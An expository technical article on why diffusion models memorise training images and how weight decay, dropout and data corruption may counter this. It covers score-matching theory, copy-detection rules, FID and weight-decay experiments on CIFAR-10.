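# Explicit regularisation against memorisation in diffusion models: weight decay, dropout and corrupted training data

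## How a diffusion model comes to copy its training images

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL·E 2 all work this way, and the same method can produce video, sound and molecular structures. Engineers train such a model by adding noise to real images and adjusting the network until it predicts the clean image well from the noisy one. Most images that a trained model generates do not look much like any image in the training set, but sometimes the model produces a near-copy of a particular training image. Researchers call this memorisation.

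In machine learning, regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers add some of it deliberately, by shrinking the network's weights slightly at every training step (weight decay), setting a random share of its internal activations to zero (dropout), or damaging the training images and captions before the network receives them (data corruption). Whether these measures stop a diffusion model from copying, and what drawbacks they have, depends on why it copies, which has a fairly simple mathematical explanation.

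Copying is a problem because the copied picture may show a private person or belong to an artist who never agreed to its use. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, pointed to lawsuits then under way over whether companies that sell image generators are liable for such replicas. Other researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, add that copying is a symptom of poor variety, since a generator that can only return its training images produces nothing new.

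### Adding noise and taking it away

Treat a clean image $y$ as a long list of pixel values. To make a noisy image, draw an independent random number from a bell curve for every pixel, multiply it by $\sigma$, and add it on:

$$x = y + \sigma n .$$

The number $\sigma$ is the noise level. Some versions of the method also shrink the clean image by a factor $\alpha$ before adding noise. Here $\alpha = 1$, which makes no important difference because rescaling undoes the shrinking. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) introduced the widely used EDM recipe in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. In EDM, $\sigma$ runs from 0.002 to 80, while the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the noise is invisible at the lowest level and hides the image completely at the highest.

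The network's job is to estimate $y$ from $x$ and $\sigma$. Write its estimate as $D(x;\sigma)$ and call it the denoiser. Each training step picks a training image, a noise level and some fresh noise, feeds the noisy image to the network, and nudges the weights so as to reduce the squared error of the estimate. Averaged over images and noise, the quantity that training tries to minimise at each noise level is

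$$\mathcal{L}(D;\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\lVert D(y+\sigma n;\sigma) - y\rVert^2 ,$$

and the full objective is a weighted average of this over noise levels. Many implementations have the network predict the noise $n$ instead. The two tasks are equivalent, because anyone who knows $x$, $\sigma$ and the noise can work out the clean image by subtraction.

This objective has the name denoising score matching. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, $\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma)$: at any point in the space of images, it is an arrow that points towards places where noisy images are more common. The best possible denoiser determines it exactly, through the identity

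$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma) = \frac{D(x;\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score is the vector from the noisy image to the denoiser's estimate, divided by the variance of the noise. A network that learns to denoise images therefore also learns the score, even though nobody can write down the probability density of photographs.

Generation runs the noising backwards. It begins with pure noise at the highest $\sigma$ and works down a list of decreasing noise levels $\sigma_0 > \sigma_1 > \dots > 0$. In its simplest form, each step computes the denoiser's estimate and then moves the current image part of the way there:

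$$x_{i+1} = D(x_i;\sigma_i) + \frac{\sigma_{i+1}}{\sigma_i}\,\bigl(x_i - D(x_i;\sigma_i)\bigr).$$

If the noise level halves, the image moves half the distance to the estimate. The early estimates are blurry averages, and they sharpen as the noise falls. The last step, to $\sigma = 0$, replaces the image with the estimate. Karras and colleagues use a more accurate version with a correction at each step. It needs 35 evaluations of the network to make one image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs. Other versions add a little fresh noise along the way.

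With an exact score and small enough steps, the generated images follow the same distribution as the images that were noised. In training, those are the training images, so a model that learned this score exactly would reproduce them.

### What the perfect denoiser does

Ideally, the average over $y$ in the objective would run over every image the true distribution could produce. In practice, it runs over $N$ training images $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Karras and colleagues give a short derivation of how this changes the solution.

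The density of noisy images is now a sum of $N$ bell-shaped bumps of width $\sigma$, one centred on each training image. Fix one noisy image $x$. Up to a constant factor, its contribution to the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\;\lVert D(x;\sigma)-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

If the denoiser may be any function at all, its value at this $x$ places no constraint on its value anywhere else, so one can minimise the expression separately at every point. It is a quadratic in $D(x;\sigma)$ and has a single minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

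$$D(x;\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

The perfect denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images, with weights that add up to one and favour the images closest to $x$. Each weight also has a plain meaning: $w_i$ is the probability that $y_i$ is the image underneath the noise, given that one sees $x$ and that every training image was equally likely beforehand. Statisticians call such an average a posterior mean, and the optimum appears under that description in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026). Putting the formula into the identity for the score gives the empirical score,

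$$s(x;\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\frac{y_i - x}{\sigma^2},$$

in which every training image pulls $x$ towards itself, with a force in proportion to its weight.

As $\sigma$ falls, the weight concentrates on the training image nearest to $x$. Suppose the squared distance from $x$ to the farther of two training images exceeds the squared distance to the nearer one by $\Delta$. The nearer image then has $e^{\Delta/2\sigma^2}$ times the weight of the other. With $\Delta = 1$, that factor is about 1.6 at $\sigma = 1$, about 260 at $\sigma = 0.3$, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $\sigma = 0.1$, where the farther image contributes almost nothing. With real images, the nearest one dominates at larger $\sigma$, because the squared distance is summed over thousands of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph) and $\Delta$ is often much larger than 1.

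When $\sigma$ is instead much larger than all the distances, the weights are nearly equal and the denoiser returns roughly the average of the whole dataset. Karras and colleagues computed the formula on CIFAR-10, which is small enough to allow it, and got a featureless mean image at high noise and a sharp training image at low noise.

Generation with the empirical score thus starts without favouring any training image and ends up converging on one. Baptista and colleagues prove a version of this. They divide the space of images into cells, one per training image, each containing the points closer to that image than to any other. They then follow the noise-removing process, without added randomness, from an arbitrary starting point down to $\sigma = 0$. Any point at which it settles is either a training image or lies exactly on a border between cells. If it is a training image, the remaining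 distance to it shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$. Borders are infinitely thin, so a random start should practically never lead to one. They state this as a conjecture, and their numerical experiments agree with it. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the whole procedure as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, points out that the empirical score exactly reverses the process of adding noise to the training set, so sampling with it must reproduce training images.

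### Two training points

The smallest interesting case, which Chen uses too, has "images" made of a single pixel and a training set of two: $-1$ and $+1$. The weights are $e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}$ and $e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2}$, each divided by their sum. Most of the terms cancel, and the perfect denoiser comes out as

$$D(x;\sigma) = \frac{e^{x/\sigma^2}-e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2}+e^{-x/\sigma^2}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

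For a noisy value of $x = 0.3$ at $\sigma = 1$, the source is $+1$ with probability 0.65 and $-1$ with probability 0.35, and the denoiser returns about 0.29. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the probability for $+1$ is above 0.998 and the denoiser returns about 0.997. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the denoiser approaches a step function that equals $-1$ for every negative $x$ and $+1$ for every positive $x$. A generated value that is positive at any stage therefore stays positive and ends at $+1$, and a negative one ends at $-1$. Only a value of exactly zero stays at zero, on the border between the two cells.

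Suppose that $-1$ and $+1$ were just two draws from a smooth distribution, such as the standard bell curve, which has the same mean and variance as the pair. The best denoiser for the bell curve is $x/(1+\sigma^2)$, and its score is $-x/(1+\sigma^2)$. The table compares the two cases at $x = 0.3$.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Denoiser, two points | Denoiser, bell curve | Score, two points | Score, bell curve |
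|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.291 | 0.150 | −0.009 | −0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.240 | 2.13 | −0.240 |
| 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.275 | 7.75 | −0.275 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.297 | 70 | −0.297 |

When there is little noise, a denoiser should leave 0.3 about where it is, because that value is plausible under the bell curve. The denoiser built from the two points moves it to 1 instead. The score this implies grows without limit as the noise vanishes, while the true score remains finite. Baptista and colleagues identify this blow-up as the driver of memorisation.

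Chen notes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, is infinite between the model's output, a pair of spikes, and any smooth density on the interval from $-1$ to $+1$. Chen also shows that if a gentler slope through zero replaces the sharp step, many of the generated values fall between the two training points. A useful regulariser would have to do something similar in many thousands of dimensions rather than one.

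### What holds trained models back

A diffusion model that exactly minimised its training loss would copy its training images. Most well-trained models produce new images, so they must have stopped short of that minimum. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained an EDM model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and found no copies among 10,000 generated images. With 1,000 photographs and much longer training, more than 90 per cent of the generated images were copies.

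Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast diffusion models with supervised learning, where a large network can fit every training label perfectly and still do well on new examples, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. In a diffusion model the training error cannot reach zero, because the noise leaves doubt about which clean image was the source. (In the two-point case, the best guess of 0.29 at $\sigma = 1$ is wrong whichever point was the true one.) The empirical score has the lowest possible training error, and a model that reaches it produces copies. Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, concluded from their experiments that memorisation and generalisation exclude each other.

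The gap between memorising and generalising can vary with the noise level. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* compared how well EDM models denoise training images and held-out images. At intermediate noise levels, the model labelled "1K" denoised the training images better than the held-out ones, which suggests that a network first begins to fit individual images at these levels.

Regularisation is anything that keeps a model away from the exact minimum. Explicit regularisation is a term, a random operation or a change to the data that somebody deliberately adds to training for this purpose, such as weight decay, dropout or data corruption. Implicit regularisation arises without anyone adding it. Marion and Wu sort its proposed sources into three families. The network may be too small for the number of images. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may never reach the minimum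 because training ends too soon or because its steps are too large to settle into a narrow valley. Or the architecture may favour some functions over others, as a convolutional network does by applying the same small filters everywhere in an image.

Implicit and explicit regularisation overlap. Stopping early is implicit when the training budget runs out and explicit when someone stops in order to avoid copies. Chen remarks that ordinary gradient training without any penalty seems to favour smooth functions in small networks, much as weight decay does. *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics* (2026) credits both kinds together for the ability of diffusion models to generalise, and names too few training images and overlong training as the conditions that push a model back towards the empirical optimum. Explicit methods are hard to test because they always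 act on top of an implicit restraint of unknown strength, so experimenters must first find a setting where the model copies without the method. Baptista and colleagues observed in 2025 that the remedies proposed until then had not been widely adopted in practice.

### Telling a copy from a new image

Showing that a method reduces copying requires a rule for what counts as a copy. The memorisation ratio is the share of generated images that the rule flags, so it means little unless the rule is stated.

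One common rule for identifying copies measures the distance from each generated image to its nearest and second-nearest training images, as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. The generated image counts as a copy if the nearest distance is less than one third of the second-nearest, as with distances of 2 and 7. A new picture should be about equally far from its two closest neighbours, whereas a copy is much closer to one of them. The rule comes from Yoon and colleagues. Gu and colleagues, who use it for the figures above, say that the factor of one third is empirical and matches human judgement of what looks memorised.

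Pixel distance works poorly when a copy is shifted, cropped or recoloured, so other researchers compare images in a feature space. They use a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images, and compute the similarity of the two lists, with 1 as the maximum. They usually use SSCD, a network that Pizzi and colleagues developed to find edited copies. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022), they tested it mostly on a benchmark with 1 million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 were copies that had been edited automatically or manually. Some experiments instead use DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that Meta trained without labels. Somepalli's group used both SSCD and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, in an earlier study, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). The two networks often flagged the same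 generated images, but DINO also found more varied matches that resembled each other less pixel by pixel.

The cut-off for copying is a matter of choice. Somepalli and colleagues take an SSCD similarity above 0.5 as a sign of likely copying, often of one object rather than the whole picture. Marion and Wu use 0.6. Somepalli and colleagues also report a "dataset similarity" score, the level that the top 5 per cent of generated images exceed, because a few copies would barely change an average over all images.

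They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 by generating images from 100,000 prompts written by real users and searching about 400 million training images, roughly 40 per cent of the dataset, for matches. About 1,200 generated images, or 1.2 per cent, scored above 0.5. They think the true rate is probably higher because the search misses some matches, though a few of the hits were false alarms caused by plain textures. Both kinds of rule have weaknesses that matter a good deal for judging whether one specific image is safe.

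A low memorisation ratio is easy to achieve by making a bad model, so experiments also need a measure of quality. The standard one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They pass the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and record the activations near its final layer. They summarise each set by its mean $m$ and its covariance matrix $C$ (how the features vary, separately and together), and compute

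$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

where the subscript $w$ marks the real images. With one feature instead of many, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower is better, and zero means that the two summaries agree. When Heusel and colleagues blurred, swirled or blacked out parts of face photographs, the FID rose steadily with the damage. For scale, the EDM recipe reached 1.79 on CIFAR-10.

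FID barely detects copying. A model that output random training images would have a near-perfect FID against the training set, and Gu and colleagues found near-optimal FID in models that had memorised a large share of their data. Computing FID against held-out images does not help much. Marion and Wu tracked FID against both training and test images and saw little or no difference, even after copying had begun. Both sets are samples from the same distribution, so generated images that are close to one set are also close to the other.

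Marion and Wu separate two properties that people often group together as "generalisation". Novelty means that the generated images are not copies of training images, and fidelity means that they are of good quality and match the true distribution. Neither is enough alone, because pure noise is perfectly novel and copied training images have high fidelity. A remedy for memorisation therefore has to raise novelty without giving up fidelity, and a result that reports only one of the two is little evidence that a remedy works.

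### Four responses

Researchers disagree about where to intervene, and whether to intervene at all. Some would restrain the network with weight decay, dropout or a penalty on the size of the learned score, so that it cannot reproduce the steep steps of the empirical score. Others would corrupt the training images, at all noise levels or only at high ones, reasoning that a network cannot reproduce an image it never received intact. Somepalli and colleagues prefer to treat specific causes in text-to-image models. They found that a highly specific caption leads the model to retrieve one training image, especially when the image and caption are duplicated many times, so they vary the captions. A growing body of theory holds that dataset size and training time already prevent most memorisation. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found in *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize* that a model starts generating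 good images early in training and starts copying only later. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large models avoid memorisation because the time a model needs to start copying grows in proportion to the number of training images. If they are right, explicit regularisation is useful mainly where data are scarce or training runs long.

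## The case for weight decay

Weight decay requires the least computation of these measures, adding one multiplication per weight at each training step. At low noise the empirical score is very steep, and a network needs large weights to represent a steep function. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so the network should learn something closer to the true score. This argument works fairly well for small networks, where researchers can check it in detail. There is much less evidence for it in the large networks that generate photographs, and their normalisation layers weaken much of the reasoning.

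### The update rule

Ordinary gradient training moves each weight $w$ a small distance against the gradient $g$ of the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the distance. Weight decay also shrinks the weight slightly:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g .$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.0002$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight loses two millionths of its value per step, which adds up only over the tens or hundreds of thousands of steps in training.

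An L2 penalty, also known as a ridge penalty, adds $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is $\lambda w$, so plain gradient descent produces exactly the update above. Most diffusion models train with an optimiser called Adam, for which the two methods differ. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and updates the weight by

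$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} .$$

Adam divides $m$, its running average of the gradient, by the square root of $v$, its running average of the squared gradient, so all weights move at a similar pace. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam computes $m$ and $v$ from $g + \lambda w$ and so divides the shrinking term $\lambda w$ too. Weights with large gradients then shrink more slowly than weights with small gradients.

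AdamW, a variant of Adam, computes $m$ and $v$ from $g$ alone and multiplies the weight by $(1-\eta\lambda)$ separately. A coefficient of 0.05 therefore has a quite different effect in AdamW than as a penalty inside Adam. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a study of networks that learn a general rule long after they have fitted their training data, uses AdamW's separate decay step to raise or lower the decay temporarily in the middle of training without changing the loss function.

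### Why small weights should favour the true score

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the smoothness argument in detail. It measures steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a small change in a function's input can change its output. For the score, the slope at a noisy image $x$ is

$$\nabla s(x;\sigma) = -\frac{I}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[y \mid x]}{\sigma^4},$$

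where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathrm{Cov}[y \mid x]$ measures how uncertain the clean image $y$ remains once one knows $x$. With the empirical score, the only candidates for $y$ are the training images. Take the point halfway between two training images at distance $r$, with all the others much farther away. Each of the two has probability one half, so the variance along the line between them is $r^2/4$, and the slope of the score in that direction is $r^2/4\sigma^4 - 1/\sigma^2$.

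The paper proves a general version. If the training images are far enough apart relative to the noise level $\sigma$, the Lipschitz constant of the empirical score is at least $r_{\min}^2/16\sigma^4 - 1/\sigma^2$ and at most $r_{\max}^2/4\sigma^4 + 1/\sigma^2$, where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest distances between training images. The constant therefore grows like $1/\sigma^4$ as the noise vanishes.

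With the two training points $-1$ and $+1$, the slope of the empirical score at zero is 12 at $\sigma = 0.5$, about 112 at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 9,900 at $\sigma = 0.1$. The slope of the bell curve's score never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

For a multivariate Gaussian, the Lipschitz constant of the true score is $1/(\sigma^2+\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the distribution's smallest variance in any direction. This stays bounded as $\sigma$ shrinks, provided $\tau$ is not zero. In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels are so alike that the variance in many directions is close to zero, and the true score then steepens like $1/\sigma^2$. The true and empirical denoisers still differ in this case. In a direction with variance $\tau$, the Gaussian's denoiser has slope $\tau/(\tau+\sigma^2)$, which is always below 1, while the slope of the empirical denoiser halfway between two training images a distance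 $r$ apart is $r^2/(4\sigma^2)$, which grows without bound as $\sigma$ shrinks.

The size of a network's weights limits how steep the network can be. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch a vector by a factor of at most the matrix's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches anything. The steepness of a plain network is therefore at most the product of the sizes of its matrices. Halving every weight in a ten-layer network lowers this limit by a factor of 1,024, and a network with a low enough limit cannot reproduce the steep parts of the empirical score.

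The training loss, however, favours the empirical score. *Provable Separations* shows that, at each noise level, the true score's loss exceeds the empirical score's by the average squared difference between the two scores over noisy training images. For data in well-separated clusters, this gap is at least of order $d/\sigma^2$ at low noise, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. It remains large unless the number of images grows exponentially with $d$. Weight decay must penalise steepness by more than this gap.

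One weakness of the argument is its focus on the lowest noise levels, because copying may not start there. In an experiment from *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* on 1,024 greyscale celebrity photographs from CelebA, leaving intermediate noise levels (steps 100 to 350 of the noise schedule) out of training cut copying from 75 to 9 per cent. By the time the noise is very low, a generated image has usually settled near one training image, far from the steep borders. Weight decay would also have to smooth the score at intermediate noise levels, where the difference between the empirical and the true score is less extreme.

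### Does copying need a bigger network?

*Provable Separations* also compares how large a ReLU network must be to approximate the empirical score and the true score. For an error of about $\epsilon$, the network it constructs for the empirical score has a number of non-zero weights proportional to the number of training images $N$, apart from logarithmic factors. The size of the network for the true score grows like $\epsilon^{-d/2\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the data distribution is, and does not depend on $N$. The paper concludes that memorising, unlike learning the distribution, takes a network that grows with the dataset.

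The theorem is weaker than this conclusion because both sizes are upper bounds, so smaller networks may also be enough. For images, the bound for the true score is also far larger than the number of training examples. With $d = 3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, $\beta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is about $10^{768}$, compared with 50,000 training images. The size needed for copying still plausibly grows with $N$, since a network that can return any of $N$ unrelated images has to store them in its weights.

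In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) study data drawn from $K$ bell-shaped clusters, using a model that is itself a mixture of $M$ clusters, where $M$ is its capacity. Such a model can learn the true clusters, or it can place its $M$ components on $M$ of the training images and ignore the rest. They hypothesise that a trained model does whichever gives the lower training loss. They calculated the value of $M$ at which copying starts to give the lower loss, and their trained models switched from generating new samples to generating copies close to that value. This supports limiting a model's capacity, though their theory covers the number of components rather than the size of weights.

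Gu and colleagues trained EDM models of different widths (the number of channels in each layer) on CIFAR-10 photographs and recorded the largest training set for which at least 90 per cent of the generated images were copies. Raising the width setting from 128 to 320 increased this size from about 1,000 to about 5,000 images. Depth had a much less regular effect, and adding layers beyond a certain point reduced copying. A wide model with 219 million parameters reached 5,000 images, while a deep one with 138 million reached only between 1,000 and 2,000. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can memorise.

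*Provable Separations* tested the effect of capacity on CIFAR-10 by pruning rather than weight decay. The experimenters trained a diffusion transformer, which uses attention layers instead of convolutions, on 5,000 photographs. They removed the 20 per cent of its attention heads (the units that compare different parts of an image) that mattered least at low noise, then briefly trained the rest. Copying fell from 73.8 to 68.6 per cent, and FID improved slightly, from 15.5 to 15.1. Removing heads at random cut copying further, to 66.9 per cent, but worsened FID to 17.1. Choosing the heads carefully seems to have protected quality more than it reduced copying, and about two thirds or more of the generated images were still copies in every case.

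### What a network with small weights learns

With very weak weight decay, a network still fits its training data almost perfectly, but it ends up with the smallest-weight fit of the many possible. Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out what this fit looks like for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They considered noise low enough that the noisy copies of different training images do not overlap, so a network can map every noisy copy exactly to its source.

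For the two points $-1$ and $+1$, the solution is a ramp. Within distance $\rho$ of each training point, the denoiser returns that point. Between these two regions, it follows the straight line $x/(1-\rho)$. The radius $\rho$ covers the noisy copies and shrinks with $\sigma$. Chen found nearly the same shape by training small ReLU networks on the two points with several strengths of weight decay.

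This is because limiting the size of the weights in such a network amounts to limiting the total change in the function's slope. The ramp bends only twice. At $\sigma = \rho = 0.3$ its slope rises from 0 to 1.4 and returns to 0, a total change of about 2.9, whereas the perfect denoiser $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ has a total change of about 22.

The ramp changes where generated values end up. If $\rho = \sigma$, the perfect denoiser takes a value of 0.3 at $\sigma = 0.3$ to $+1$ as $\sigma$ falls to zero without added randomness. With the ramp, the value moves outwards only to 0.43, a new value between the two training points. Any value between $-0.7$ and $0.7$ at that noise level ends at a new value. A value of 0.8 is already on the flat part of the ramp and ends at $+1$, so this smooth denoiser still returns training points from some starting values.

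Zeno and colleagues extend the result to training images that are at right angles to one another, with one image at the origin. Images drawn at random in high dimensions are roughly at right angles. Each training image contributes its own ramp, so generation can stop at the corners of a many-dimensional box, which include the training images and all their sums. If the noise level falls quickly enough, generation can also stop partway along an edge or face of the box.

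Their simulations used 31 such points in 30 dimensions and a separate small network for each of 150 noise levels. Of all the sums of two training points, 98.6 per cent were stable points. When they ran the full generation process from 500 random starts, many samples ended at sums or on the surface of the box, but somewhat more ended at training points. This is because the early, high-noise steps pull every sample towards the average of the training set, which is closer to single training points than to large sums. When they repeated the experiment with ordinary Adam training and weight decay, samples again ended at training points, at sums and on the surface of the box, but when they removed weight decay, no samples ended at sums.

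Small weights therefore produce new outputs in this setting, but they do not stop the model from reproducing training points. Zeno and colleagues prove that each training point remains a stable stationary point for any denoiser that maps a whole neighbourhood of the point onto it. It is also unclear how useful the new outputs are. The sum of two photographs is a double exposure, which the one-third rule would count as new because it is equally far from both. Zeno and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may add features instead of pixels, and they compare this with Stable Diffusion's tendency to combine a memorised foreground with a memorised background. That is a reasonable guess, but their theory covers only networks with a single hidden layer, which they list as a limitation.

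Imposing smoothness directly reduces copying. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) softens the weights of the empirical score so that the nearest training image no longer dominates completely, which lowered the share of copied images on a small dataset of cats and caracals. According to the paper, neural networks do some of this smoothing on their own, but the effect is slight on a small dataset, where a network can fit the spiky empirical score. The result supports the link between smoothness and novelty, but it does not show whether weight decay makes a large network smooth enough.

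### Tests on synthetic data

*Provable Separations* tested weight decay on points from eight bell-shaped clusters in 32 dimensions. It identified copies with the one-third rule and used average log-likelihood to measure how well the model had learned the distribution. With 3,200 training points, a wide network with light decay copied heavily and learned the distribution badly. Moderate decay reduced the copying and improved the fit. With 10,000 points there was little copying, and strong decay made the model worse while a wider network made it better. Choosing a decay setting therefore requires knowing whether the model would copy without it.

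*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) instead measures when small diffusion transformers, trained on synthetic data that obey a hidden rule, learn the rule and when they start copying. It counts the rule as learned when more than 90 per cent of generated samples follow it, and copying as begun when more than 10 per cent are copies. A useful regulariser would delay copying more than it delays learning the rule. In one sweep, on data with a parity rule, weight decay had no strong effect on either time. In another, more decay generally delayed copying but also affected when the model learned the rule, and a decay of 0.3 gave the longest interval between the two. The benefit seems to depend on the task.

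Regularisation has worked less well in diffusion models that generate the weights of other neural networks. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) tested common training changes for reducing copying in image models, including regularisation. It measured novelty by the distance from each generated network to the nearest training network, and quality by how well the generated networks worked. No change made the outputs much more novel without lowering their quality.

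### Weight decay on photographs

The standard recipes for image diffusion models, including EDM, set weight decay to zero. Recent work on copying often does the same. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, uses Adam without weight decay for its CIFAR-10 and CelebA models. Gu and colleagues instead trained EDM models on 1,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with seven values of weight decay. They ran each model for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training images), ten times the usual length, and reported the highest copying rate it reached. The table leaves out the two smallest non-zero values, which made almost no difference.

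| Weight decay | Copies, 1,000 images | FID, 1,000 images | Copies, 2,000 images | FID, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 8.0 | 60.9% | 14.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.1% | 9.4 | 58.4% | 12.8 |
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 13.5 | 35.9% | 17.0 |
| 0.05 | 13.8% | 41.1 | 0.03% | 51.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 63.8 | 0.00% | 48.2 |

Weight decay has little effect up to 0.001. Between 0.01 and 0.05, copying drops sharply, but the FID roughly triples. On these figures, the decay values that prevent copying also greatly reduce image quality.

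That reading is a little too harsh, because Gu and colleagues computed the FID against the same 1,000 or 2,000 images they used for training, which favours copies. A flawless model that copied nothing would still score well above zero, since the mean and covariance of so few photographs are poor estimates of the true ones. The table of FIDs doesn't include the baseline that would help, which is the FID of new real photographs against the same small set. Part of the rise in FID therefore comes from the model no longer copying, but probably not all of it, particularly with 2,000 images, where the FID goes from 14 to 52.

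The most encouraging result came from a decay of 0.01 with 2,000 training images, which cut copying by 25 percentage points and raised the FID by less than 3, but more than a third of the generated images were still copies. Gu and colleagues tested no value between 0.01 and 0.05, so a better compromise may exist in that range. They ran each setting only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the large drops, because the copying rate varied by less than 0.2 percentage points when they repeated two other experiments with different random seeds.

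### Why there is a threshold

If the decay acts directly on the weights, as in AdamW, simple arithmetic goes some way towards explaining the sudden drop. With 1,000 images and batches of 512, 40,000 epochs make about 78,000 training steps. At a learning rate of 0.0002, and ignoring the gradients, each weight ends up multiplied by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{78{,}000} \approx e^{-15.6\lambda} .$$

This factor is about 0.98 for a decay of 0.001, 0.86 for 0.01, 0.46 for 0.05 and 0.21 for 0.1. With 2,000 images there are twice as many steps, so the factors become 0.97, 0.73, 0.21 and 0.04. The pattern matches the table quite well. Copying barely changes when the weights keep 86 per cent of their size, falls substantially when they keep 73 per cent, and almost vanishes in both cases where they keep 21 per cent.

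This calculation may not apply, however, because Gu and colleagues name Adam as their optimiser, not AdamW, and do not specify how the decay enters. In PyTorch, the library most researchers use, Adam's weight-decay option adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient, so this is probably what they did. The threshold would then have a different origin. Suppose a weight is 0.1 and its typical gradient is 0.001. At a decay of 0.001, the decay term is a tenth of the gradient and has little influence. At 0.05, it is five times the gradient. Adam rescales the dominant term to a full-sized step, so the weight would move towards zero by up to 0.0002 per step and could get there in about 500 steps. Almost any weight without a strong loss gradient to counter the decay would disappear early in training.

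The two accounts differ on what determines the critical decay value. If decay is applied directly to the weights, the critical value depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If it is a penalty inside Adam, the critical value depends on the size of the gradients and hardly at all on the length of training. The greater effect of decay on the larger dataset fits the first account, though 2,000 images are harder to memorise anyway. The collapse in quality fits the second better, since gradients could easily offset a gradual halving of the weights over 78,000 steps. A decay value that worked in this experiment is unlikely to work for a model with a different optimiser or training length.

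### What normalisation does to the argument

The smoothness argument depends on the size of the weights limiting the steepness of the network, which it often doesn't do in networks with normalisation layers. A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard mean and spread. Doubling all the weights of the layer before it therefore doesn't change the function the network computes, because the rescaling cancels the doubling. Shrinking those weights can likewise leave the network as steep as before. The U-Nets that Gu and colleagues trained contain normalisation layers throughout, as do diffusion transformers.

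Weight decay still affects such networks, mostly by changing how fast they learn. If a layer's weights grow by a factor $c$ and the function stays the same, the gradient becomes $c$ times smaller, because a given change in the weights now matters less. The weights are also $c$ times larger, so the relative change from one step of plain gradient descent is $1/c^2$ as large. The effective learning rate is therefore roughly $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, and shrinking the weights raises it. Adam cancels the change in the gradient but not the change in the weights, so its relative step is still only $1/c$ as large. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that with normalisation, the L2 penalty has no regularising effect and acts only through the learning rate, an influence that Adam removes only in part.

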